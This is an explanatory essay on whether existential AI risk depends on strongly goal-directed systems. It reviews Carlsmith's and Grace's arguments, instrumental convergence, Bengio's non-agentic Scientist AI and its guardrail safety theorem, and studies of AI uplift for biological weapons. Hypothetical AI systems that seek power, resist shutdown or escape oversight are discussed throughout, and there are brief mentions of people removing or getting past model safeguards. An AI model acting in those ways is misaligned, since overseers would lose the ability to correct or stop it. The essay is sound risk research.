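# Does catastrophic AI risk depend on strongly goal-directed systems?

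## What does the usual argument for AI catastrophe assume about goals?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause, or help people cause, harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. In May 2023, hundreds of experts signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) mentions several routes to such harm, including misuse by people with bad intentions, interactions among many AI systems, and loss of control over systems that seek power in pursuit of goals nobody intended.

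The best-known argument concerns loss of control, and it assumes that some advanced AI systems will be strongly goal-directed (the agency premise). A system is goal-directed, or agentic, if it chooses actions because they make some outcome more likely, and does so across varied circumstances. Hadshar lists among the argument's preconditions that the systems must "pursue goals consistently over long time periods". AI could instead stay closer to a tool, which carries out a request and takes its goals from the person using it. If the agency premise is false, or holds only occasionally, part of the argument fails. How much fails depends on which steps require the systems to have goals.

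The answer also depends on which kind of disaster is meant. A catastrophe is harm to very large numbers of people, from which humanity may still recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A disease that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but an existential one only if the survivors could never rebuild. It is fairly easy to see how a malfunction or a malicious user could cause a recoverable catastrophe. Permanent loss is harder to explain, and that is mainly what a goal-directed opponent is supposed to account for.

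### Carlsmith's premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most careful versions of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He starts from a type of system with three properties.

Carlsmith uses the term APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware) for an AI system with three properties. A system with advanced capability outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. A system that does agentic planning has objectives, uses models of the world to choose plans for achieving them, and carries those plans out. If it also has strategic awareness, those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over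 people and the physical environment. Roughly, it could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could, and it would use the answers in its planning.

The definition of agentic planning excludes AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, because although it plans, its model of the world covers only the Go board. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not make a language model an agentic planner either, because the model does not produce the plan to promote an objective of its own.

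The argument then runs through six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which takes the earlier ones as given:

- It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
- There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
- It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
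- Some deployed APS systems will meet situations in which, because of problems with their objectives, they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage, taken together, as the mark of high impact.)
- Some of this power-seeking will scale, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
- This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

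Carlsmith assigned a rough probability to each premise, but the argument's structure matters more here than the numbers. A system that did a trillion dollars of damage before people shut it down would cause a disaster, but the word "existential" applies only if the power-seeking grows until no one can reverse it. Even then, he limits the last premise to disempowerment that AI systems force on people, since humanity might one day choose to share power with them.

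Carlsmith introduces goals at the start, in his definition of agentic planning, and every later premise relies on that definition. He includes them because he distinguishes passive harm from active harm. Contamination from a nuclear plant is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread, whereas a capable planner with the wrong objective would work against the people trying to contain it. He grants that AI that doesn't seek power could do a lot of harm, but argues that the harm would stay closer to the limits of the power the system already had, and that the system would not fight to keep that power once people moved to stop it.

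### Grace's three steps

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) set out a shorter version of the argument for existential risk ("x-risk") in order to look for holes in it. In this version, if people build superhuman AI, any given system is likely to be goal-directed, and the outcomes such systems aim at will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will be able to take control of it, either in a rapid coup or by slowly accumulating money and influence.

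Grace identifies three considerations behind the opening step. First, goal-directed behavior is worth money. Second, machine learning may produce goal-directed systems without anyone intending it. Third, coherence arguments hold that a system with conflicting preferences has reason to make them consistent, so a slightly goal-directed system would tend to become strongly goal-directed. Grace doubts that this third consideration is as strong as it sounds. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas equal to oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its ranking of oranges and pears is unstable and sets them equal. It now rates bananas, oranges and pears equal, but it prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such changes are rarer than real improvements, but she does not know,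 and nothing guarantees that a series of local repairs ends in a single sensible goal.

There are separate reasons to expect that an AI's goals would be bad. It seems hard to find a useful goal that is safe to pursue without limit, and easy to find one that is useful at first but eventually disastrous, such as maximizing a company's revenue. Also, no one knows how to reliably give a system exactly the goal they have in mind.

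Grace and two co-authors later revised the case in *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 wiki page from AI Impacts, the research group where she works. Its opening step concerns only "at least some" superhuman systems, which makes it much harder to deny than a claim about any given system. But the argument must then explain how a few goal-directed systems among many harmless ones could determine the future. The page's explanation is partly that different parties will build systems with different goals and the more successful systems will spread, and these may well not be the safer ones.

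Grace's deeper objection is that "goal-directed" may mean one thing in the claim that companies will want such systems and another in the claim that bad goals would make them deadly. Companies will pay for a system that gets a job done. The claim about bad goals requires a system driven to control everything that could affect the outcome, and getting from the first kind of system to the second requires a further argument.

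### Why power helps with almost any goal

That further argument is usually instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means are useful for nearly every end. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom gave the classic statements, and Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's list: staying in existence, keeping one's goals from being changed, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals, which is why "power" has become the usual shorthand for the whole list. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals seem compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but the two would compete for energy if both projects might fail without enough of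 it.

OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Although they got no reward for controlling objects, the hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, and later to lock the ramp that the seekers were using to climb in. Carlsmith considers this a rudimentary case of resource acquisition, but says it is unclear how much planning to attribute to the players.

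All of this shows that power would be useful. To conclude that a system will seek power, one also has to assume that it takes the opportunities that serve its goal, including opportunities unlike any it has met before. Carlsmith gives an example in which that assumption fails. An AI system runs an electrical grid, and a flaw in its objectives causes it to send electricity only to town A during certain storms, when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. People may suffer as a result, but the system poses no threat to humanity's future if it never considers plans such as breaking into other computers or blocking the engineers who come to fix it. For this reason, Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim, and he accepts that training might produce systems whose planning leaves out power-seeking. He expects that to be difficult, because such a system would have to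 repeatedly overlook an option that it can easily recognize and that would work.

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith went further and said that he had earlier left the idea "too amorphous". He argued that, besides having some incentive to seek power, a system must have plans that govern what it does, and its later behavior must stick to the plan. It must also care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, has no time to benefit from hacking into extra computers. His earlier *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sorts such conditions into features of a system's planning, features of its motivation, and the incentives it faces overall. The incentives depend heavily on how easy a takeover would be. An AI that could take over the world with little effort and by many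 routes would need only a slight preference for the result. For an AI without that advantage, the incentives also depend on its chances of success, what it would have to do along the way, and how good its alternatives are.

Some researchers have tried to prove the link between goals and power-seeking mathematically. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that if one shuffles the rewards attached to the states an agent can reach, at least as many arrangements favor keeping options open as favor closing them off, which tends to make avoiding shutdown optimal. David Thorstad replies in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that we can learn little about the values a particular system will acquire in training by counting possible rewards. He adds that the argument for existential catastrophe requires a system to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity,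 and that a system could value power, and even pursue some of it, without going that far.

### From thermostats to maximizers

Systems vary in how likely they are to take unfamiliar opportunities, and Grace arranges them roughly on a scale. It starts with a thermostat, then a thermostat with a better algorithm, then one that also controls the windows. A system much further along finds and seizes every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, which includes upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the surrounding culture and building a mining empire. The far end is the utility maximizer, an idealized agent that always does whatever scores highest on one fixed ranking of outcomes, given its beliefs. No physical system could carry out the necessary computation, so every real system falls short of this ideal. Grace calls things that push toward a goal but fall short of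 the ideal "pseudo-agents", and she counts people among them. She also warns that one scale may not be enough, since a system's tendency to make itself more consistent could vary separately from how consistent it already is.

Her "weak pseudo-agents" are systems that make some outcome much more likely while acting even less like maximizers than people do. They do not look for novel ways to bring the outcome about or modify themselves to pursue it better. Her example is a household robot controlled entirely by a huge set of if-then rules, which assign a movement to every position the robot can be in. One rule, for instance, is that if its body is in the hallway, it moves north. With enough well-chosen rules, the robot would reliably tidy the house. But it does not search for ways to tidy, so there is no reason to expect it to find a strange new one, or to cope in a building unlike the ones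 its designers had in mind. It also would not be under any pressure to become a more coherent agent, unless some of its rules happened to lead that way.

The robot is an example of weak agency because of what it fails to do in new situations. Its if-then rules are weaker evidence than they seem. Carlsmith points out that all complex thinking is made of simple steps, and that a person planning a trip to New York is also, at some level, a large collection of if-thens. Enough rules of the right kind could therefore add up to planning. To tell whether a system is weakly agentic, we have to see what it does when the familiar route is blocked and an effective but unfamiliar one is open.

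On that basis three terms can be fixed:

- A strongly goal-directed (or strongly agentic) system pursues the same outcome consistently, over long periods, and seeks out new means to it.
- A weakly agentic system tends to bring about an outcome in familiar circumstances without seeking every effective means to it. The tidying robot belongs here.
- A patchily agentic system is strongly goal-directed in some contexts or for short stretches, and not otherwise.

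People are a fair example of agents that pursue goals only some of the time. Someone who pulls a hand off a hot stove acts by reflex, but may be planning a career an hour later. Carlsmith's definition allows for this. He does not assume that an agentic planner plans in all circumstances, that its objectives are long-term or stay the same across situations, or that it maximizes anything. A system could therefore meet his definition during one task and have no goals between tasks. To that extent, his premises are less demanding than the agency premise, although it is hard to see how power-seeking could lead to permanent disempowerment if every system involved lost its objective within the hour.

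Researchers disagree about whether the economy will push AI toward being strongly goal-directed. Grace thinks buyers will often prefer something weaker, much as employers tend to prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. AI Impacts gives the example of a horse, which is weakly agentic and plausibly worth far more than a horse that zealously optimized for something. Carlsmith expects planners to be much more useful for work in new circumstances with little room for trial and error, such as running a scientific program or a military campaign. Both views could be right, in which case the most likely result is a great many weakly goal-directed systems and some strongly goal-directed ones.

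### Where else the optimization could happen

Some people infer that existential risk becomes negligible if strongly agentic models never arrive. Weakly agentic models do not search for new means to an end, but the inference also requires that nothing else does. Optimization is any process that searches among options and keeps those that score best by some measure, and it can happen outside a single model.

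A user can supply the goal and the persistence, and use AI to find the means. A scaffold, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a loop in which to act repeatedly, can also supply the goal and the persistence, while the model only works out the next step. Many moderately agentic systems, none dangerous alone, might together find and exploit opportunities that no single one would have pursued. Optimization might also be strong but last only for a single episode, meaning one continuous run of a system on a task from start to shutdown. Weakly agentic systems could also help engineers build a strongly agentic successor. Some selection happens without any agent planning it, as when a training process keeps whatever behavior scores well or a market keeps whatever makes money.

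## Would AI without goals of its own make existential risk negligible?

Carlsmith worries about planners with the wrong objectives because they would work against the people trying to contain them. If that is the only way to lose everything, AI without goals of its own could not cause an existential catastrophe, whatever else went wrong. Stated as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

1. Humanity will permanently lose control of its future only if it faces an adversary that keeps adapting to every attempt to stop it.
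2. Only something with a persistent goal keeps adapting in that way.
3. Weakly agentic AI has no persistent goal.
4. The other harms that AI could do are bounded, and people can recover from them.
5. Therefore, if AI stays weakly agentic, the existential risk from AI is negligible.

Suppose a faulty AI model recommends the wrong drug doses in thousands of hospitals. Many patients might die, but doctors would notice, administrators would switch the model off, and the model would do nothing to stop them. According to the argument, catastrophes of this kind could happen, and could even be very large, but they could not be permanent.

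Several writers have defended parts of this argument, though none of those discussed below draws the conclusion in so strong a form.

### Purposeful AI that stays within bounds

In a world of weakly agentic systems, Grace suggests, some might try to make money on the stock market, others might direct traffic, and one might try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They would plan strategically and forecast business conditions. The Walmart system would behave only like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It would not develop nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brain, because its designers did not build it to behave that way. It would often be unclear what, if anything, such a system wanted overall, as it is with companies and people today.

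Grace thinks buyers will often prefer something weaker than a maximizer. Handing over an objective saves a buyer the labor of deciding each step. However, if a powerful optimizer does terrible things when its objective is slightly wrong, a less powerful one should do moderately bad things for the same reason, and its owner would notice. Buyers would then choose a degree of goal-directedness that gets them most of what they want without too many side effects. Grace expects that degree to be higher than is good for society, since some of the side effects fall on other people, but she sees no reason to think it would be very high.

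This is an argument about what most buyers will want. In one of Grace's scenarios, a few systems are still at least as agentic as humans, though they make up a small part of the economy. Whether those few are enough for disaster depends on how capable they are and what the rest of the world can do about them. Grace says that how much goal-directedness a disaster requires is an empirical question, and that identifying a force that pushes toward goal-directedness doesn't show whether the force is strong enough.

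Eric Drexler described an engineering version of the same picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected highly capable AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task, including the task of developing new services. A society could then have superhuman research, design and planning without an agent that pursues goals across all of them. This is a good reason to doubt that highly capable AI must take the form of one strongly goal-directed system. However, someone could still build such an agent, and could use the services to do so.

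The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to the premise that the other harms are bounded. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that people can and should remain in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They use "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

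Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests largely on how slowly new methods affect society. Companies must first turn the methods into products, and people must reorganize their work around them, which the two expect to take decades. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health software company Epic, which seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. Institutions also respond to accidents. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, markets introduced new circuit breakers.

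If harms arrive slowly and institutions keep learning from them, most should stay bounded. But the evidence is mostly about users who want their systems to work safely, and a hospital's caution does not slow down someone who wants to do damage. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to attach probabilities to it. A median outcome can be mild even if there is a one in twenty chance of disaster, so it cannot establish that existential risk is negligible. They recommend resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks, which suggests they take them seriously, and they do not claim to know what follows the world they describe.

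### Bengio's three conditions for agency

Grace and Drexler ask whether AI will turn out to be weakly agentic, while the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants to design it that way. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it.

They treat agency as a combination of three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has almost no way to act on the world. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and act on them.

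They make this last property more precise by calling a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns to fit its observations has no such preference, but it does have one if its designers count errors about one category twice as heavily. By this definition, a language model that has learned only to predict human text has no goals of its own. Developers usually add goal-directedness afterward by training the model to follow instructions and win human approval. Even without that training, a prompt that describes somebody's goals will lead the model to write what a person with those goals would write.

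Bengio and colleagues claim that a system poses the dangers of losing control only if it has broad knowledge, the means to act, and preferences, and that removing any one of these would "mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk". A system with narrow knowledge could not work out how to take over. One without the means to act could not carry out a plan, and one without preferences would have no reason to steer events one way or another.

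The claim is plausible, but the argument for it is informal, and an AI's goals and its ability to affect the world are hard to remove completely. Even a system that only answers questions affects the world through the people who act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore both remove goals and restrict the actions the system can take, because they think safety measures should be redundant.

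### How a model that only predicts would work

Scientist AI would have two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model would generate causal theories that explain the available data. The inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct.

The world model weighs theories by Bayes' rule. A theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by how probable the data would be if the theory were true. Simpler theories have higher priors, and each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior. To answer a question, the inference machine in effect takes a weighted average of all the theories' predictions. For example, if two theories remain with equal weight, and one implies that a new drug is deadly and the other that it is harmless, the system should report a 50 percent chance that the drug is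 deadly, whereas an ordinary neural network might settle on one theory and be confidently wrong.

Bengio and colleagues also want the system to distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", because humans write most of the text AI learns from. A language model learns to produce what people would say, including lies and pleas for survival. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why someone wrote X, treating the truth of X as one possible cause, along with the author's motives.

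Several features are supposed to keep the system from developing goals. It trains on fixed data, so it gets no reward for changing the world. It keeps no memory between questions. Each well-posed question has one correct probability, so the system has no room to choose an answer based on its effects.

Goals could still return in subtle ways. If designers rewarded the system for long-run accuracy, it could do better by making the world more predictable. Publishing a prediction can also make it come true. If an election forecast influences voters, several different forecasts might each come true if published, and a system that picks among them is choosing who wins. Bengio and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the forecast had no influence. They also consider whether a theory that fits the data could contain a hidden agent with its own agenda. Ten extra bits of instructions would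 make such a theory about a thousand times less probable, and an elaborate agenda would take many more bits, but they say this threat needs more research.

A system of this kind could still propose the experiments most likely to distinguish between rival theories, for people to carry out. It could also act as a guardrail, estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to build guardrails by adapting existing language models. The full version would require training from scratch, and researchers have tried the underlying methods only on small, specialized theories.

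### LawZero's safety case

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop this kind of AI, has since tried to give the safety argument a mathematical basis. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the Predictor, the component of Scientist AI that estimates probabilities. The Predictor is "disinterested" because its training gives it no stake in the effects of its predictions.

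To achieve this, they require what they call consequence-invariant training. Developers may train the Predictor to forecast the consequences of an action, including the consequences of publishing one of its own answers. But they may not reward a version of the Predictor because its answers led to good results, or even choose between two versions by checking which did better after release. Most current chatbots don't meet this requirement, because their developers train them on how human evaluators respond.

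Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues begin with a harmful event that the designers specify, such as the system's escape from human oversight. They call a Predictor dangerous if its use, even behind a guardrail that withholds risky answers, would raise the odds of that event by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers at all. Their main theorem is a bound:

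Probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The possible Predictors, as they stand before training, can be sorted into groups whose members have nearly the same error score. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. For instance, if at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous at any level of error, and training could raise that share no more than a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

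They expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many errors that all point the same way. Suppose the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severely harming 100 initially healthy users would take 100 separate misjudgments about each user, or 10,000 in total. If one Predictor in a hundred would make any given misjudgment, and the misjudgments were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

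Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. In practice, one misunderstanding could cause thousands of errors. For example, a Predictor that failed to recognize emotional dependence as harmful might misjudge most of the 10,000 replies. Bengio and colleagues reply that a misunderstanding that happens to allow the harm should be rare, and that it should tend to conflict with the Predictor's other answers, a conflict that training would penalize. That may be right, but it needs to be tested in a working system.

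The proof takes only a few lines if we assume that training cannot multiply the share of dangerous Predictors very much. Nobody can directly compute *R* or *C*. Finding many dangerous Predictors at one level of error could refute a claim that *R* is small, but failing to find them would not confirm it. The paper also states requirements for the step that turns raw text into statements about who said what, but gives no finished method for it.

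Bengio and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover misuse of an honest Predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, interactions between several Predictors, or the safety of agentic software built around a Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on assuring the safety of whole systems, accordingly treats Scientist AI as one component to combine with independent verification and operational controls.

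That last exclusion is especially important because they rely partly on agentic software to answer the objection that AI without goals could not compete. The objection is that useful systems must run searches, use tools and adapt, which looks like agency. They reply that explicit, audited code or human staff can do the acting, while the Predictor only predicts. This would make the goals easier to inspect, but the system as a whole could still have them.

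### Definitions and facts in the argument

If the LawZero approach worked, it would be the best support so far for the premise that AI has no persistent goal, at least for one component of one design. However, the argument as stated makes that premise true by definition, because a system that kept devising new ways around its opponents would not count as weakly agentic. We cannot learn from the definition which real systems are weakly agentic. It also leaves out patchily agentic systems, which may look harmless most of the time.

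The premise that only a persistent goal produces an adapting adversary is partly a matter of definition too. If "adversary" means something that is trying to defeat us, then any adversary must have a goal. But people can also lose to something that adapts without trying, as when bacteria evolve resistance to one antibiotic after another. If bacteria count as adversaries, persistent goals are not necessary. If they don't, it is no longer obvious that humanity could lose control only to an adversary.

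Whether only an adversary can cause permanent loss is an empirical question. Adversaries may be especially dangerous, but a large enough asteroid could kill everyone without having any goals. Defending the claim that permanent loss requires an adversary therefore means showing that AI without goals could never help cause harm on that scale. The 2025 paper on Scientist AI lists bioweapon design among the ways people could misuse the system, and says that technical measures alone cannot deal with such risks.

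The LawZero theorem cannot show that permanent harm always takes sustained coordination, because it applies only to harms that require many coordinated errors. Its case for safety rests partly on such coordination being unlikely to happen by chance. A harm that needed only one or two honest mistakes would fall outside the theorem.

The argument also has a logical gap. Even if permanent loss of control requires an adversary with a persistent goal, and no AI system has such a goal, the adversary could be a person. A government that wanted to rule forever could use tireless, obedient AI to watch its citizens and put down revolts, and the first three premises don't rule this out. The harms considered in the LawZero paper include a concentration of resources in a single actor, who may be a third party. To exclude such cases, the argument would need a further premise that only an AI with its own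 goals could make the loss permanent.

The conclusion holds only while AI stays weakly agentic, which depends on every developer with the resources to build stronger agents. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that hostile actors might turn a non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and acting on the answers. They also suggested that humanity might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against such a system. If so, AI without goals would reduce the danger but not end it.

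### How small is negligible?

The argument gives much better support to a weaker conclusion, that existential risk would be smaller if AI had no goals of its own. Some routes to disaster would disappear, and others would no longer involve an AI actively opposing us, which should make many failures easier to stop. Bengio and colleagues' claim about their three conditions fits this conclusion. They speak of mitigating risk, say "most categories", and are discussing loss of control, which is only one source of existential risk.

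A much smaller risk of extinction is not necessarily negligible. To use invented numbers, if strongly goal-directed AI had a 10 percent chance of causing extinction and removing its goals eliminated nine tenths of that risk, a 1 percent risk would remain. With about eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths, not counting people who might have lived later. Even a risk of one in a thousand would be equivalent to eight million.

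Anyone who calls the risk negligible therefore has to show that every remaining route to catastrophe carries very little risk, because these risks add up. The overall risk also depends on how likely somebody is to build strongly goal-directed systems anyway. In the same example, if AI without goals carried no existential risk but there was a one in five chance that somebody would build strongly goal-directed systems, the overall risk would still be 2 percent.

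## Could people cause a catastrophe with AI that has no goals?

A person who wants lasting power, or a great many deaths, can supply the goals that a weakly agentic system lacks. In Nick Bostrom's paperclip story, someone builds a superhuman AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI works out that it will make more if it takes control of the world's resources, including the matter in human bodies. The story could be changed so that the system is just as good at engineering and logistics but forms no plans and doesn't understand its own position in the world. Its owner plans the campaign, breaks it into steps the system can carry out, makes the decisions at critical moments, hides the work from anyone who might stop it, and runs more copies of the system as his power grows. In the end nearly everyone is dead or powerless, as in the original story.

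Carlsmith's APS systems make their own plans and understand how gaining power would help them. When a person uses AI that has no goals to cause a catastrophe, the person does both. Hackers divided the work in roughly this way in a 2025 espionage campaign. The harm is the same whether or not the person and the system together count as an agent. Instrumental convergence applies to people too, since money, weapons and influence help with most human ambitions.

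The human owner has limits that a strongly agentic system might not. He can direct only so many copies of the AI at once, and he has to sleep. He must also send messages, move money and probably recruit helpers, and the police or an intelligence service might notice any of these activities.

Governments have dealt for decades with dual-use technologies, which people can use for good or harm, such as nuclear physics and research on dangerous pathogens. Advanced AI may differ from these in three ways. It could help with research, persuasion, hacking and strategy, whereas nuclear weapons only destroy. Anyone who has a copy can make another for almost nothing. And it may keep improving, so regulators would have to keep adapting to it. Copying is probably the most important difference. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling uranium and plutonium, but people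 don't need any scarce material like these to download a published model. This argument applies only to work that software can do, because someone who copies a model would still have to obtain any laboratory, factory or army they needed.

Another objection is that misuse could be terrible without being existential. But if the owner in the story succeeds, he permanently takes control of the future from nearly all of humanity by force, and it hardly matters that he keeps control of his own. He might also decide that the survivors are a threat and kill them. These are good reasons to call the outcome existential, but they don't show that it is likely, because the story assumes that he succeeds.

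People could still use AI to cause a catastrophe even if researchers learned to make it do exactly what its user intends, because it would also do what a malicious user intends. Developers can train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone with their own copy may be able to undo that training.

For AI that stays narrow or tool-like, much of the remaining risk depends on what makes worldwide totalitarian rule and war between great powers more likely, and on what makes the misuse of AI, including for weapons, more likely or more harmful. AI systems might also become beings that people can wrong, for example by making them suffer, but that would be harm to AI rather than a catastrophe people cause with it. Some other worries seem easier to handle. If AI products become as addictive as drugs, many people will learn to avoid them, and if one system runs an entire electrical grid, its operators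 have strong reasons to prepare for its failure.

### Mass-casualty weapons

Until now, large projects have needed the labor of many people, which has protected us from projects that most people would refuse to join and some would report to the police. According to AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024), AI will let very few willing people carry out large projects, making it easier to attempt something like genocide. AI Impacts notes that the argument does not establish how strong this effect is.

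In this case, a person who wants to kill provides the money, materials, workspace and physical labor, and uses the AI for knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself. The more immediate concern is that AI lowers the barriers for people who already want to do harm.

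Most of the evidence is about biology. Researchers call the help that AI gives beyond what people could get from the internet "uplift". METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But answering these questions is different from doing laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the difference directly. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the best language models of the time, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that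 together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and in how to use language models, and the judges didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, AI could have had a large effect in either direction, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to about 2.6 times that rate. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at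 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Some people took this as evidence that tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice, protects us. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that in one of the tasks, many had trouble choosing the right materials, a step that came before any hands-on work and could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them, or 41 percent, succeeded.

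Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway, so 41 percent may be too high. Still, bad advice from the models clearly held some novices back, and the same researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If they are right, repeating the trial with newer models could show a larger effect. In a related essay, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse, because they think the simplest kinds require only basic laboratory skills.

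AI already helps much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the models' full benefit. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

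Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run its own trials, and the results have changed as the models improved. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) recounts that in 2024 the company found no evidence that Claude helped people with basic laboratory procedures. In a later trial, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. Carrying out such a plan would also take practical skill, materials and persistence. Anthropic still added stricter protections to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

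Anthropic has a higher threshold, called CB-2, for models that could help develop novel chemical or biological weapons. The company decided that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did not cross this threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results from the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. Teams of experts used the model on difficult research scenarios, and graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without it, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. Yet no submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and doing calculations, but it overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

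Zvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that the company hasn't explained what score would have changed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company also changed the threshold itself in 2026, which makes judgments about different models harder to compare. The evidence does suggest that known weapons are the more immediate problem. A model can gather and explain what scientists have already worked out long before it has the judgment to invent something new.

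People other than novices are also a concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of user. A lone attacker gains information but still has to do the physical work. An organized group can pool skills and equipment to act on the information. Insiders can get around checks that would stop an outsider. States gain least in relative terms, because they already have experts, but a small improvement to a large weapons program may matter more than a large improvement to a hopeless one. The trial of novices therefore offers limited reassurance, because advice that a novice couldn't use may be all a trained biologist needs.

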